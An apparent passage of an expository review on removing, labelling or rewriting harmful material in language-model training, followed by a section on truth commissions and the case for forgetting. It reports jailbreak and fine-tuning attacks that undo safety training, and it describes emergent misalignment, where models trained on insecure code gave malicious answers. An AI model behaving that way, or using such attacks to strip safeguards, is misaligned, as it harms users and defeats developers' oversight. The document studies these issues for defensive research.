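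Other tests are too easy. In TOFU, a widely used benchmark, researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors and then try to remove those facts. Deeb and Roger warn that such tests may overestimate how long the unlearning of pretraining knowledge would last. Some attacks instead make unlearning look less effective than it is, because they cause a model to produce text it never learned. An audit therefore needs controls to distinguish such text from recovered knowledge.

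Many assistants also store information outside the weights. In an audit described in the survey, researchers planted test secrets in an assistant's conversation history, then deleted the original entries. They could still extract some of the secrets word for word, because the assistant had kept summaries. Deleting the summaries as well stopped the leaks in these tests.

In July 2026, Shankar and colleagues concluded that no type of method they reviewed produced a model equivalent to one retrained without the data it was meant to forget. They also found that the standard benchmarks measure suppression well but can't certify that the information is gone. The newest methods make relearning much harder, but nobody has shown that they remove the information completely.

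### What policymakers can expect

An international report prepared for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit stated that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making weapons. Bogen and colleagues think such hopes are confused in several ways. Suppressing an output doesn't satisfy a law that requires the removal of data, and a model can still produce an output after the relevant data is removed, as their Spiderman example shows.

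Users can also supply information a model lacks. A model retrained without one person's records might still infer that person's health from a few details in the prompt and what it learned about similar people. Harmless answers can also have harmful uses. An explanation of a single chemical reaction might be the last thing someone needs to make a poison. Developers often can't say where the dangerous material ends. Someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from school chemistry, but a model that had forgotten school chemistry would be much less useful. Bogen and colleagues advise policymakers to ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

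A defender of unlearning could accept all this and reply that few safeguards are guaranteed to work. After relearning, the biology model in the table answered 26% of questions correctly with the combined method and 50% with RMU. The model trained with the combined method would be less help to an attacker, even if a more determined one could recover more. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning may have limited benefits, so their argument is strongest against claims that it ensures compliance with a law. Some of their points, such as the one about prompts, apply equally to filtering.

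They also predicted that technical solutions were unlikely to improve much soon. Relearning results from 2025 and 2026 suggest this was too pessimistic. But even with a better algorithm, people would still have to decide how much chemistry a model should forget.

### What people who ask to be forgotten want

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) look at unlearning from the point of view of the people who request it. They distinguish a model that never knew something (or has unlearned it exactly) from one that has forgotten it imperfectly and one that knows it but does not act on it. In their invented example, anonymous posts falsely accuse a man called Dorian of fraud. The posts disappear from the web, but a model trained on them keeps repeating the accusation. Approximate unlearning might stop this in ordinary conversations, but Dorian would expect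 the accusation to be gone completely.

Aslam and colleagues argue that people can sometimes legitimately demand that a model forget something. They draw on the philosopher Rima Basu, who holds that forgetting can be a moral duty when outdated facts would unfairly define a person. They add that we can only demand what is possible. A company can retrain a model, whereas nobody can precisely erase a friend's memory of an embarrassing evening. Stability AI retrained its image model Stable Diffusion for version 2.0 after removing explicit images from the training data, but it kept the work of artists who had objected to its use. Aslam and colleagues take this as evidence that companies could often do more than they choose to.

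This example shows that retraining is possible, but a company that retrains for a new version can't necessarily do so for every complaint. What people can fairly demand depends on the cost of retraining as well as whether it is possible. A developer could at least leave Dorian's posts out of the next model's training data. Aslam and colleagues recommend that developers state which kind of forgetting they aim for and justify any choice that falls short of exact unlearning.

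They also consider the reply that suppression would be good enough if it never failed. They compare this to a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to use the records. Even if the promise were reliable, citizens could object that the state shouldn't have the records at all. The comparison is persuasive for private medical details. It is weaker for the debt notice, because a newspaper published it lawfully and it would do little harm in a model that could never reveal it. No developer can promise today that a model will never reveal what it has learned, so the two sides would often agree in practice.

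Aslam and colleagues also warn that powerful people could use unlearning to rewrite history. The method that makes a model forget someone's debt could also make it forget the Duluth lynching, and users would have no easy way to notice.

### Can a model recognise what it has forgotten?

RMU doesn't teach a model to refuse, so a model that has unlearned the virus technique this way may invent a method when someone asks for it, as a filtered model may.

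In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep one subject, such as medicine, and to forget everything else by giving all possible next tokens nearly equal probabilities. When a request produces such an even spread, the software returns a fixed refusal. In four models with 1 to 7 billion weights that kept medicine, plain harmful requests succeeded at most 1% of the time and jailbreaks at most 0.3%. With ordinary unlearning on harmful examples and the same refusal rule, jailbreaks succeeded 21–42% of the time.

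But this method detects unfamiliar requests rather than harmful ones. By design, the medical model should also refuse a question about the causes of the First World War. And it might tell a user what dose of a drug is lethal, because it kept its medical knowledge. This could be acceptable in a hospital's question-answering tool, but not in a general assistant.

A model used for content moderation must recognise harmful material, not just refuse to produce it. Researchers seem to have hardly measured how well a model recognises such material after unlearning it. Xu and colleagues compare unlearning studies on six kinds of evidence, including resistance to attack and the preservation of other abilities, but the ability to recognise the forgotten material is not among the six.

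The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Orgad and colleagues. Their altered assistants rarely wrote harmful answers but could still explain why a request was harmful. The assistants had kept the underlying knowledge, which makes suppression easy to reverse and may also be why they could still recognize harm. Suppression is therefore a reasonable choice for the forum post, where the aim is a model that understands abuse without writing it. For the virus paper, a developer who publishes the weights needs to remove the technique, and would have to accept a model that knows too little to judge a suspicious request in detail.

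The developer could leave recognition to a separate classifier. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must have learned what Spiderman looks like, so the system as a whole has not forgotten him. This is less of a problem if the classifier can only return a score and can't explain the virus technique. But this approach works only while the developer runs the system, because someone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out.

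## Retention: harmful material kept with context and correction

Retention with context leaves harmful knowledge in a model and is meant to change how the model uses it, whereas filtering and unlearning are meant to produce a model without that knowledge. For example, a developer might want a model to know how racists have talked about their victims, and also that such talk is cruel and false. Whether the model learns both depends partly on where the explanation appears in the text, because a language model predicts each word only from the words before it.

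### Three forms of context

A developer could put a label before the caption of the Duluth postcard, such as "The next text describes the victims of a racist murder." The developer could instead add a critique after the caption, explaining that people bought such postcards to celebrate the killing, or replace the caption with a new account that keeps the facts and drops the original wording.

Each form has a different training loss. Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens of the harmful text, c the label, k₁, k₂, … the tokens of the critique, and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the rewritten account.

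Label first: −log p(x₁ | c) − log p(x₂ | c, x₁) − …

Critique after: [−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − …] + [−log p(k₁ | x) − log p(k₂ | x, k₁) − …]

Rewritten account: −log p(y₁) − log p(y₂ | y₁) − …

When a warning label comes before harmful text, the model predicts every harmful word with the label in its context, so it can learn that such words follow a warning and rarely appear without one. When a critique comes after the text, the model has already predicted the harmful words by the time it reaches the critique. The loss on those words is exactly what it would be if the text appeared alone, so within that document the critique can't change how the model learns them. Training on the critique only teaches the model that criticism comes next. A rewritten account leaves out the original words entirely.

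Suppose 1,000 training passages begin with "These people are" and 100 of them are abusive. Of the abusive passages, 40 continue with "vermin", and none of the others do. Without added context, the model's best estimate of the probability that "vermin" comes next is 4%. If a label precedes each abusive passage, the estimate is 40% after a label and 0% without one. If a critique follows each abusive passage instead, the estimate is still 4%. Replacing the abusive passages with accounts that don't repeat the insult lowers it to 0%, but leaves the model with no example of how abusers use the word.

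A real model only approaches these values. It uses the same weights for labelled and unlabelled text, so training it to produce abuse after a label may also make it more likely to produce abuse without one. Similarly, training on many critiques may change how the model represents abuse in general, even though no critique directly affects the words before it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a model learned the *frame*, meaning the judgement surrounding a harmful text, or only the content.

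### Labels in front of the text

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) labelled training text by its toxicity without removing any of it. They cut the text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. About 4% scored 0.5 or more, which they counted as toxic. Their MEDA method puts a score such as "toxicity: 0.5" in front of a sample, while their INST method uses a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." INST labelled 90% of the toxic samples as toxic and 90% of the least toxic samples as non-toxic. For comparison, they also trained models on data in which non-toxic samples replaced the toxic ones.

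Each model then wrote 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts. Ordinary models produced at least one toxic continuation for about 36% of the prompts. The table shows how much each method reduced this share, averaged over models with 357 million and 1.3 billion weights.

| Training data | No label in the prompt | "Non-toxic" label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic samples replaced | −17% | not applicable |
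| Score as label (MEDA) | −11% | −54% |
| Sentence as label (INST) | −8% | −61% |

The labels reduced toxicity far more than filtering did when the prompt contained a non-toxic label, but less than filtering did when it had no such label. The weaker result without a label is a little surprising, because only about 0.6% of the unlabelled samples in INST's training data were toxic. A model that had made full use of the labels would have associated a missing label with harmless text. However, the prompts came from a collection designed to elicit toxic text, so their content was evidence of the opposite.

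Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a toxic label in the prompt would make the model produce toxic text. A company that runs its own model can add the right label to every prompt and keep users from changing it, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights.

There is little evidence that the labels improved recognition. The group tested how often the models, when detecting offensive text, ranked an offensive example above a harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and the small models scored between 50% and 57% whatever their training. Among larger models with 8.3 billion weights, the ordinary one scored 54.7%, the filtered one 61.0% and the one with INST labels 61.7%.

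Li and colleagues, who ran the 4chan experiment, later tested both methods on models with about 1 billion weights. With a non-toxic label in the prompt, INST lowered the toxicity score on ToxiGen from 41.40 to 18.99. On RealToxicityPrompts, the collection used in 2023, it lowered the score only from 31.15 to 30.09. The benefit of labels is less reliable than the first study suggested, although the two results don't contradict each other outright, because the later study scored the output differently and used different training data.

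Labels can express preferences other than low toxicity. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using human preferences in pretraining to reduce falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and bad code. The best was *conditional training*, which automatically scores each sentence or line and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether the score reaches a threshold. The resulting models did as well on ordinary tasks as models with standard pretraining, and they satisfied the preferences much better than models that received feedback only in fine-tuning.

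The markers seem to work best when the model is trained with them from the start. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), introducing them during fine-tuning caused a noticeable drop in general ability and good behaviour over the first 100 million tokens. But conditional training has the same limitation as INST, since the model can still produce the unwanted text when given the "bad" marker.

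#### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* uses a similar idea in fine-tuning. When a developer has to fine-tune a model on examples that contain unwanted behaviour, such as code that cheats on its tests, the developer asks for that behaviour in the training prompts and omits the request when the model is in use. The request already makes the behaviour likely, so the model can lower its loss without becoming more inclined to cheat in general.

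*Alignment Pretraining* calls inoculation prompting one of the best defences against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. In a control experiment, they trained models on the same code, but with prompts explaining that the user needed insecure code for a computer security class. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned.

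This control is strong evidence that a model can learn a frame, because only the frame changed. The models had finished pretraining, though, so they had already learned what a security class is. A model early in pretraining still has to learn what a warning means. *Alignment Pretraining* does not settle whether something like inoculation could work at that stage. Its own method, adding documents about well-behaved AI, did not prevent emergent misalignment.

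### Safety Pretraining

Maini and colleagues combined rewriting, labels and refusal training. Their classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5. A Meta model with 8 billion weights rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3, using 12 formats that included podcasts and classroom lectures. For texts that scored 4 or 5, a model instead wrote dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request and explains why. It then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which the group calls moral education.

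The rewriting instructions asked the model to give a warning before any sensitive idea, explain why the idea is sensitive, and make each sentence safe when read alone. The last rule is useful because training software may split a document, leaving the second half without a warning that appeared only at the top.

#### The rewritten caption

The original web page surrounds the Duluth caption with an image count and an invitation to join the conversation, and contains no criticism of the murders. In the rewritten dialogue, the parent condemns them, so a model trained on the dialogue learns about the murders and the judgement together.

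The printed opening leaves out the date, the place and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The last is arguably the most disturbing fact in the caption, because it shows that many people approved. The parent calls the murders "very hurtful things" and attributes them partly to "a lack of understanding". A parent might well speak this way to a small child, but a model also has to answer historians and descendants of the victims, for whom this language is much too mild.

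#### What each step contributed

The group pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights and gave all of them similar post-training, including examples of refusal. Attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time on every model. But after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, many attacks worked again. The table gives the attack success rate after this fine-tuning. From the third row on, each row adds to the one above it.

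| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| With moral education | 23.0% |
| With harm markers and guided decoding | 8.3% |

These figures come from a chart in the April 2025 preprint. The preprint's text, however, gives 20.0% for moral education, and its abstract gives 8.4% for the last row. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Maini and colleagues also report an overall reduction from 38.8% to 8.4%.

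Adding rewritten text to the safest text comes closest to isolating the effect of context, and it lowers the rate by 10.2 percentage points. But the rewritten text also brings back subjects that the safest text lacks. Compared with raw web text, which covers those subjects without the added explanations, the reduction is only 5.2 points. A control with neutral rewrites that kept the facts but left out the explanations would have shown how much the explanations contribute.

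The refusal dialogues lower the rate by another 8.5 points. They closely resemble the test, in which the model must refuse harmful requests, so this step mostly moves refusal training to an earlier stage. Moral education does consist of explanations, but the group added it to a model already trained on the refusals, and its articles came from the same dialogues. Its gain is the smallest in the chart, at 2.1 points, although the preprint describes it as the largest. The figure in the text would make it 5.1 points, still less than the gain from the refusal dialogues.

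The second row is the best-known result because it suggests that filtering makes a model less safe. However, keeping only text with a score of 0 excludes even mildly sensitive text. A developer who removed only text with scores of 4 and 5 might get a different result.

#### Harm markers and guided decoding

The largest reduction, in the last row, came from combining three changes. The group inserted markers into unsafe pretraining text, added some marked examples to post-training, and changed how the model chooses its words.

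The markers take up about 5% of positions in an unsafe passage and never appear in a safe one. Because the positions are random, a marker can come after harmful words as well as before them. It therefore works less as a warning than as a built-in classifier. If the model has learned the pattern perfectly, then at any point in a text

p(next token is a marker) ≈ 0.05 × P(passage is unsafe, given the text so far)

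A marker probability of 4%, for example, implies an 80% chance that the passage is unsafe.

SafeBeam, the guided decoding method, uses these probabilities while the model writes. It keeps several candidate texts, extends each with likely next tokens and computes the probability that a marker would follow. It discards the half most likely to be followed by a marker and keeps the most fluent of the rest. SafeBeam only ranks candidates, so it can pick the least harmful one but can't reject them all.

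When the group added the markers only in post-training, the attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30% instead of 8%. They conclude that a model has to learn the markers during pretraining. But the comparison model had standard pretraining, so it apparently lacked the rewritten text, the refusal dialogues and the moral education too.

The protection is weaker against someone who deliberately fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that doing this to the model released by Maini and colleagues raised the attack success rate above 75%, and that SafeBeam only reduced it to somewhat over 60%. O'Brien and colleagues had already found that the filtered model from Maini and colleagues' project was easy to fine-tune into bad behaviour.

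#### When to introduce the material

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same rewritten texts, refusals and markers but varied when they first appeared. One model trained on them from the start, others started after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and another trained only on safe text throughout. Before post-training, and without SafeBeam, the safe-text model was the least safe, and the models that started at 20% or 60% did best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was better.

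The models that started earlier were also trained on more of the added material. But safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so Sam and colleagues think timing itself matters. They suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language and the world before it can learn more than a shallow rule about safety.

Linear probes of the models' internal activations separated harmful from safe text most cleanly in the model that had trained with markers from the start. Starting early without markers helped only slightly. This is evidence that the markers taught the models a distinction, but the labels for the probes came from the same scoring system as the markers, so the models may have partly learned that system's mistakes.

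Retention may also preserve facts. The model trained with the rewritten material from the start correctly answered 12.7% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. The model that first received the rewritten material 60% of the way through training showed no such benefit, scoring 5.8%.

### A verdict after each passage

*Beyond Safe Data* split training documents into segments of up to about 100 words and put a short verdict after each one. A small classifier judged each segment either "safe" or "unsafe", and gave unsafe segments a category such as violence. A marker that ends the text followed each unsafe verdict.

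Under this loss, a verdict can't change how the model learns the words before it. Training on verdicts teaches the model to judge what it has just written and to stop if it judges the text unsafe. The method is therefore meant to keep harmful passages short, not to make them less likely. In post-training, the model also learns to judge the user's request before answering.

Another model learned to give verdicts only in post-training. It caught fewer unsafe answers than the model that had practised throughout pretraining (80.4% against 91.2%), but its precision was slightly higher (97.8% against 94.9%). When the researchers fine-tuned both models on harmful examples, it soon stopped giving verdicts, while the other model continued for longer. This comparison isolates the effect of pretraining better than most in *Safety Pretraining*, and it suggests that the model that practised throughout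 pretraining learned the frame.

But in these tests, the habit lasted only when the developer mixed a few safety examples into the fine-tuning data and began each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these two measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the model can easily leave both out.

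#### A test of rewriting in an invented world

The same researchers built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which they could define harm exactly. They classed a statement that drug B leads to heart failure as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. They classed a statement that starts from heart failure and names drug B as a way to cause it as harmful, because a poisoner could use it. They trained small models on different versions of this data and taught them all to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked the models by writing the first word of the answer for them, or by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

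After the researchers removed the harmful statements, the two attacks still succeeded 30.6% and 43.2% of the time. The models had learned what drug B does from the harmless statements and could work backwards from that. When the researchers instead rewrote the harmful statements to describe the outcome as dangerous, the success rates were higher, at 43.0% and 62.0%. The rewritten statements still linked the drug to its effect, so the models learned that link, and the warning didn't prevent the attacks from extracting it.

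Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome brought both attack success rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The best compromise was to remove only the harmful statements and add verdicts to the rest. The attacks then succeeded 7.6% and 2.2% of the time, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

The models had only 135 million weights, and the warnings followed a template. Varied explanations might teach a larger model more. Still, the experiment fairly shows what happens to a precise fact, because a warning doesn't make the fact less true or useful to a poisoner.

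### Text about misbehaving AI

Much web text about dangerous AI is critical, so it can help test whether models learn from context. Safety researchers, for example, describe deceptive AI systems in order to warn against them. If models learned the criticism along with the description, such warnings should make them behave better. Yet in *Alignment Pretraining*, models trained on ordinary text about AI chose harmful actions more often than models trained with that text filtered out. They may have learned from the warnings that AI systems misbehave, but not that they shouldn't. The filter also removed stories about evil machines and much neutral discussion, so that text may have caused the difference instead.

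The researchers also generated nearly 15 million documents about AI systems in 2,671 invented situations. In some documents the AI took the harmful action and in others the safe one, and the documents explained why it had rejected the alternative. On questions about the same situations, documents about harmful choices raised the rate of misbehaviour from 45% to 51%, while documents about safe choices lowered it to 9%. The safe examples also reduced misbehaviour on questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had generated no documents. The harmful examples had no effect on the textbook questions, so the models seem to have learned what an AI did in particular situations without drawing a general lesson from it.

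Many of the good examples describe the harmful option and the AI's reasons for rejecting it, so they resemble retention with context. The paper suggests that this may help explain why they worked better than filtering, which leaves a model with hardly any examples of AI facing a difficult choice. But the experiment included no model trained on harmful examples with a critique attached, or on good examples that never mentioned the harmful option. Imitating good behaviour could therefore explain the result just as well as understanding the reasons for it.

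After post-training, however, the model with extra harmful examples misbehaved less than the ordinary one, which resembles the 4chan result. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with extra good examples misbehaved 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The good examples lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four percentage points. They worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, so a developer could try this without training a new model from scratch.

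### Does understanding harm protect against it?

Maini and colleagues defend retention by comparing a model with a child. Adults don't expose small children to everything at once, but they eventually introduce subjects such as violence and injustice at home or in a classroom, where someone can explain them. The researchers argue that a model likewise needs to understand why a request is harmful. Harmful requests can be disguised in endless ways, and a model that has only memorised which ones to refuse will miss new ones. They add that the explanation has to come early, because post-training can remove superficial risks but not those a model absorbed at the start.

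One weakness of the comparison is that a child who understands cruelty usually also comes to care about the victims, whereas a model may not. The training loss rewards predicting the parent's explanation just as it rewards predicting the caption, so a model could become very good at moral lectures and equally good at abuse. Defenders of retention can answer that this would already be progress, because post-training could then favor one of two clearly separate kinds of writing. The probes in the follow-up study give this answer some support.

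Explanations can also teach the harm itself. A good account of why a recruitment leaflet works on lonely young men describes which fears it plays on and in what order. This helps the next recruiter as much as it helps a teacher who wants to warn students, and a better explanation contains more of this knowledge. The invented drug world is a simpler example of the same problem.

It is also unclear how much of the measured benefit comes from understanding. In *Safety Pretraining*, much of the improvement comes from refusal practice and guided decoding, neither of which requires the model to know why something is wrong. A better test would train one model on explanations without refusals and another on refusals without explanations, then compare them on kinds of harm absent from both training sets. If the model trained on explanations refused more of these new requests, memorised refusals would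 be unlikely to explain the difference.

Finally, a fairly small model wrote the explanations here, producing far more text than people could check. In a critical edition of a hateful book, by contrast, historians sign their notes and answer for mistakes. If the model often describes racist murder as a lack of understanding, the next model will learn this from a very large number of examples. Developers can now use much better models for the rewriting, which should reduce factual errors, but they would still be choosing one moral perspective for much of the training text about atrocity.

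### The four examples

Context and correction help least with the virus paper, because the technique remains usable whatever label or critique accompanies it. A rewritten account is safe only if it omits the technique, which has the same effect as filtering.

Putting a label before the forum post works well if the developer runs the model and controls the prompt. If the developer publishes the weights, it is safer to replace the post with a rewritten account, which could report that forum users compared a minority to vermin and wanted to drive them out. The model would learn what "vermin" means when applied to people, with less practice in writing the abuse. It might be worse at recognising crude or unusual insults, because it would have seen few originals.

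The lynching caption is the one case where a critique after the text may be enough. Its wording is neutral, and the harm comes from repeating it without comment. A model that recites the caption and then explains the crime does what a good history book does. A critique also keeps every fact in the caption, which the published rewrite does not.

A correction to the debt notice could add that the person later repaid the debt in full. This would make the model's answer fairer, but an employer who asked about the name would still hear about the auction. Removing the name from the notice would protect the person better, and the model could still learn how such auctions worked.

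## Truth commissions and the case for forgetting

Developers who keep harmful text with an explanation hope that a model will learn from a wrong by seeing it condemned. Many governments have hoped the same of their citizens. After a dictatorship or civil war, some have set up truth commissions to investigate and publicize abuses, while others have chosen to leave the past alone.

### How a truth commission works

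The researcher Priscilla Hayner lists four features of a truth commission in *Past Truths, Present Dangers* (2000). It deals with the past, investigates a pattern of abuses rather than one event, is temporary and ends with a report, and has official backing. A criminal trial determines whether particular people are guilty. A commission can also examine how a death squad was organised, the politics behind it and which reforms might prevent another, but it can't convict anybody.

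Commissions differ greatly in how much the public sees. Those in Latin America heard witnesses in private and informed the public only through a final report. Zimbabwe's government kept its commission's report confidential, so the inquiry produced no public acknowledgment.

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired, was far more open. Its hearings began in April 1996, two years after the end of apartheid, the country's system of white minority rule. Victims gave statements about killings, torture and other serious abuses, and some testified at public hearings. Radio stations carried hearings live, and a weekly television programme covered them for two years. The commission published its report in October 1998.

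The commission could also grant amnesty, which no earlier commission could do. According to Hayner, the people who drafted its law had studied Latin America, where many governments had pardoned everyone at once and few perpetrators had helped investigators. South Africa therefore required each applicant to disclose everything they knew about their crimes and show that the motive was political. Of 7,111 applications, the commission granted 849 and refused 5,392. Most of the rest were in categories such as "withdrawn".

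This bargain gives perpetrators a reason to talk only if they expect to be prosecuted otherwise. The commission passed more than 300 unresolved cases to prosecutors, but political interference obstructed the investigations for about twenty years. Some victims rejected the bargain. The family of Steve Biko, an activist whom the security police had killed, argued in South Africa's highest court that amnesty would deny them justice.

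### The argument for acknowledgement

Governments that torture or kill people usually deny it, and victims often can't safely contradict them. Hayner argues that a truth commission's official inquiry formally acknowledges wrongs that the state had silenced and denied. Once the state itself has published the names of the dead and how they died, its officials can't easily claim that nothing happened.

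Acknowledgement may also help victims. In *The Hope for Healing* (2000), the legal scholar Martha Minow argues that we should judge commissions by how well they address victims' trauma, as well as by whether they deter future crimes and produce a record. Her earlier article on South Africa, *Between Vengeance and Forgiveness* (1998), discusses the importance of sympathetic witnesses. A review in *The Christian Century* quotes her view that "knowing that one's tears are seen" can make grief less lonely.

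The last part of the argument is that a commission can help prevent further abuses. A commission that understands how the abuses came about can recommend changes to the police, the army or the courts. A country that condemns the abuses and makes those changes should be less likely to repeat them.

Each step can fail. Hayner concedes that some commissions lacked the money, access or freedom to report more than a small part of the truth, and a partial report might make denial easier. Governments can ignore recommendations. South Africa's government didn't pay individual grants to victims until 2003, five years after the commission had recommended them, and it paid less than the commission had proposed. Public testimony doesn't always satisfy victims. In a 1998 survey of several hundred people who had suffered abuses under apartheid, most thought the commission had failed to reconcile black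 and white South Africans and had favoured the perpetrators.

### The case for forgetting

For much of history, governments ended wars by agreeing to forget them. The Treaty of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, promised "perpetual Oblivion" for everything the two sides had done. The writer David Rieff defends this tradition in *…And if there was also a duty to forget* (2019). He thinks that societies should remember where they can, but that in some times and places the only safe choice is to forget more.

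Rieff's main reason for favouring forgetting is that people remember selectively. After a long conflict with no clear winner, as in Northern Ireland or Bosnia, each side may remember only the other's crimes. Such memories can help start the next war. Rieff acknowledges that calls to move on have also served "some of the vilest people on Earth", who wanted to escape punishment.

Spain is one of Rieff's main examples. General Franco won the civil war of 1936–1939 and ruled as dictator until his death in 1975. In October 1977, the newly elected parliament passed an amnesty that freed Franco's remaining political prisoners and also protected officials who had persecuted his opponents. The main parties largely avoided the subject afterwards, and Spain became a stable democracy. This is evidence that a country can move to democracy without a public reckoning, but not that silence caused the success,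 because Spain also had a growing middle class and hopes of joining the European Community.

The silence didn't last. A 2007 law recognised the victims and offered support to families who wanted to exhume relatives from mass graves. A 2022 law made the state responsible for finding the missing and declared the verdicts of Franco's political courts void. Neither law repealed the amnesty, so Spain now officially remembers crimes that its courts have generally refused to try. A reply to Rieff in HuffPost argues that the years of silence did lasting damage to survivors and their families, but notes that Rieff agrees Spain has little to gain from impunity now that its democracy is secure. The disagreement about Spain is therefore largely about the first decades after Franco.

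#### A right to remember

In *With a Touch of Wisdom*, the historian Antoon De Baets (2020) replies that few people hold the position Rieff attacks. Rieff describes human rights activists as demanding that everyone remember, but De Baets argues that human rights law supports no such demand. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to express opinions. De Baets treats memories as a kind of opinion, so people have a right to express them, within limits such as protecting other people's reputations. The treaty also forbids coercion in matters of belief, so nobody can force people to express memories or commemorate anything. On this view, people have a right to remember but no duty to do so, and a government can't impose a duty to forget either.

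De Baets makes an exception for education. Parents who deny the Holocaust can't keep their child out of history lessons about it if the curriculum requires them.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to force people to remember or forget, but it settles less than De Baets suggests. A government that respects everyone's right to speak must still decide whether to pay for a commission, and whether to hold hearings while both sides are still armed. Rieff's warning about selective memory bears on those decisions, which depend on how such hearings affect people.

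### Reconciliation ceremonies in Sierra Leone

*Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2016) tested this with a randomised experiment in Sierra Leone. The country's civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002, killed more than 50,000 people and displaced over half the population. Much of the violence was between neighbours. A national truth commission collected more than 7,000 statements but reached few people in rural areas, so a local organisation called Fambul Tok ("Family Talk") began holding ceremonies there.

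The 2015 working paper *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* describes the design. The researchers matched 100 groups of up to ten villages in pairs and randomly chose one group in each pair for the programme. After months of preparation, the villagers gathered around a bonfire for two days. Victims described what had happened to them, and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. Nobody faced punishment, and nobody was paid to take part. The researchers surveyed more than 2,200 people in 200 villages between 9 and 31 months after the ceremonies. Because the programme was assigned at random, other differences between the villages are unlikely to explain the results.

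Victims in villages with ceremonies were more forgiving than victims elsewhere, scoring 0.277 points higher on a scale based on questions such as whether they thought about revenge. Before the programme, people who had lost a family member in the war had scored 0.920 points lower than people who had suffered less extreme harm. The ceremonies' effect was about 30% as large as that difference.

Social ties also became stronger. People named about 11% more of their neighbours as friends or as people they would ask for help. Membership of parent-teacher associations was 25% higher, and people contributed more to shared projects. These results make it less likely that villagers were merely telling interviewers what they wanted to hear. Trust in former fighters rose too, but it is unclear by how much. The working paper gives 9%, while *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary by J-PAL,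 a research centre that promotes randomised trials, gives 22%.

But the ceremonies also harmed people's mental health. About 11% of people in the villages with ceremonies showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 8% in the comparison villages. Depression and anxiety also worsened. In the working paper, the figures of 47% for depression and 37% for anxiety compare the harm with the effect of having been maimed in the war, although J-PAL describes them as increases in how common the conditions were. In the villages that the researchers surveyed twice, the harm was still there after 31 months.

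Cilliers and colleagues conclude that a community can recover without its members feeling better, and they suggest adding longer-term counselling. Their result contradicts the hope that telling the truth heals both victims and communities, but it is consistent with Minow's narrower claim that recognition makes grief less lonely.

The experiment tested only part of what a truth commission does, because the ceremonies produced no official report and no amnesty from prosecution. The programme also set up women's groups and, in some places, communal farms, though the researchers found little sign that these additions explained the results. They note that another programme in Sierra Leone, which brought villagers together to plan development projects, had no effect on social ties. This makes it more likely that talking about the war produced the results. The study compared villages that held the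 ceremonies, where people testified publicly, with villages that did not, but people in both remembered the war, so it did not test forgetting.

### Do commissions prevent repetition?

Cilliers and colleagues also asked people whether they would fight in a future rebellion and whether they thought others in their community would. The ceremonies had no significant effect on the answers, so forgiving past violence did not noticeably change what people expected of the future.

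Open Global Rights' *New trends in transitional justice* compares 99 countries that had experienced civil war and finds that neither truth commissions nor amnesties seem to make another war less likely. By contrast, holding ten trials was associated with a risk of renewed war about 25% lower after ten years of peace. A World Bank analysis also found no effect of commissions or amnesties, but it found that renewed war was less common after trials of low- and mid-level offenders and more common after trials of leaders.

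Results for violence by governments are more encouraging. Open Global Rights reports that violent repression declined more in new or struggling democracies that had held truth commissions than in those that had not. *Truth commissions and the prevention of targeted mass killings* (Whigham, Billing and Nyseth Nzitatira, 2024) studied 27 countries between 1972 and 2018, comparing changes over time in countries that had held commissions with changes in countries that had not. It found that mass killings recurred less often after a commission, but that it made no difference whether the commission had issued a final report or recommended reforms.

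These findings don't necessarily conflict. A commission might restrain a government's own forces without removing the reasons for a rebellion. The comparisons also share a weakness that Esala and Peters describe in *Accountability for Atrocities* (2026), a review of 16 studies. Countries that set up commissions may already be more committed to peace. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, but a new government may set up a commission and stop the killing for the same reason. Only six of the 16 studies covered truth commissions. One of the 16 found that truth-seeking predicted full peace agreements only when combined with reconciliation efforts.

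The evidence therefore gives moderate support to the claim that acknowledgement can repair relationships, and weak support to the claim that it prevents repetition.

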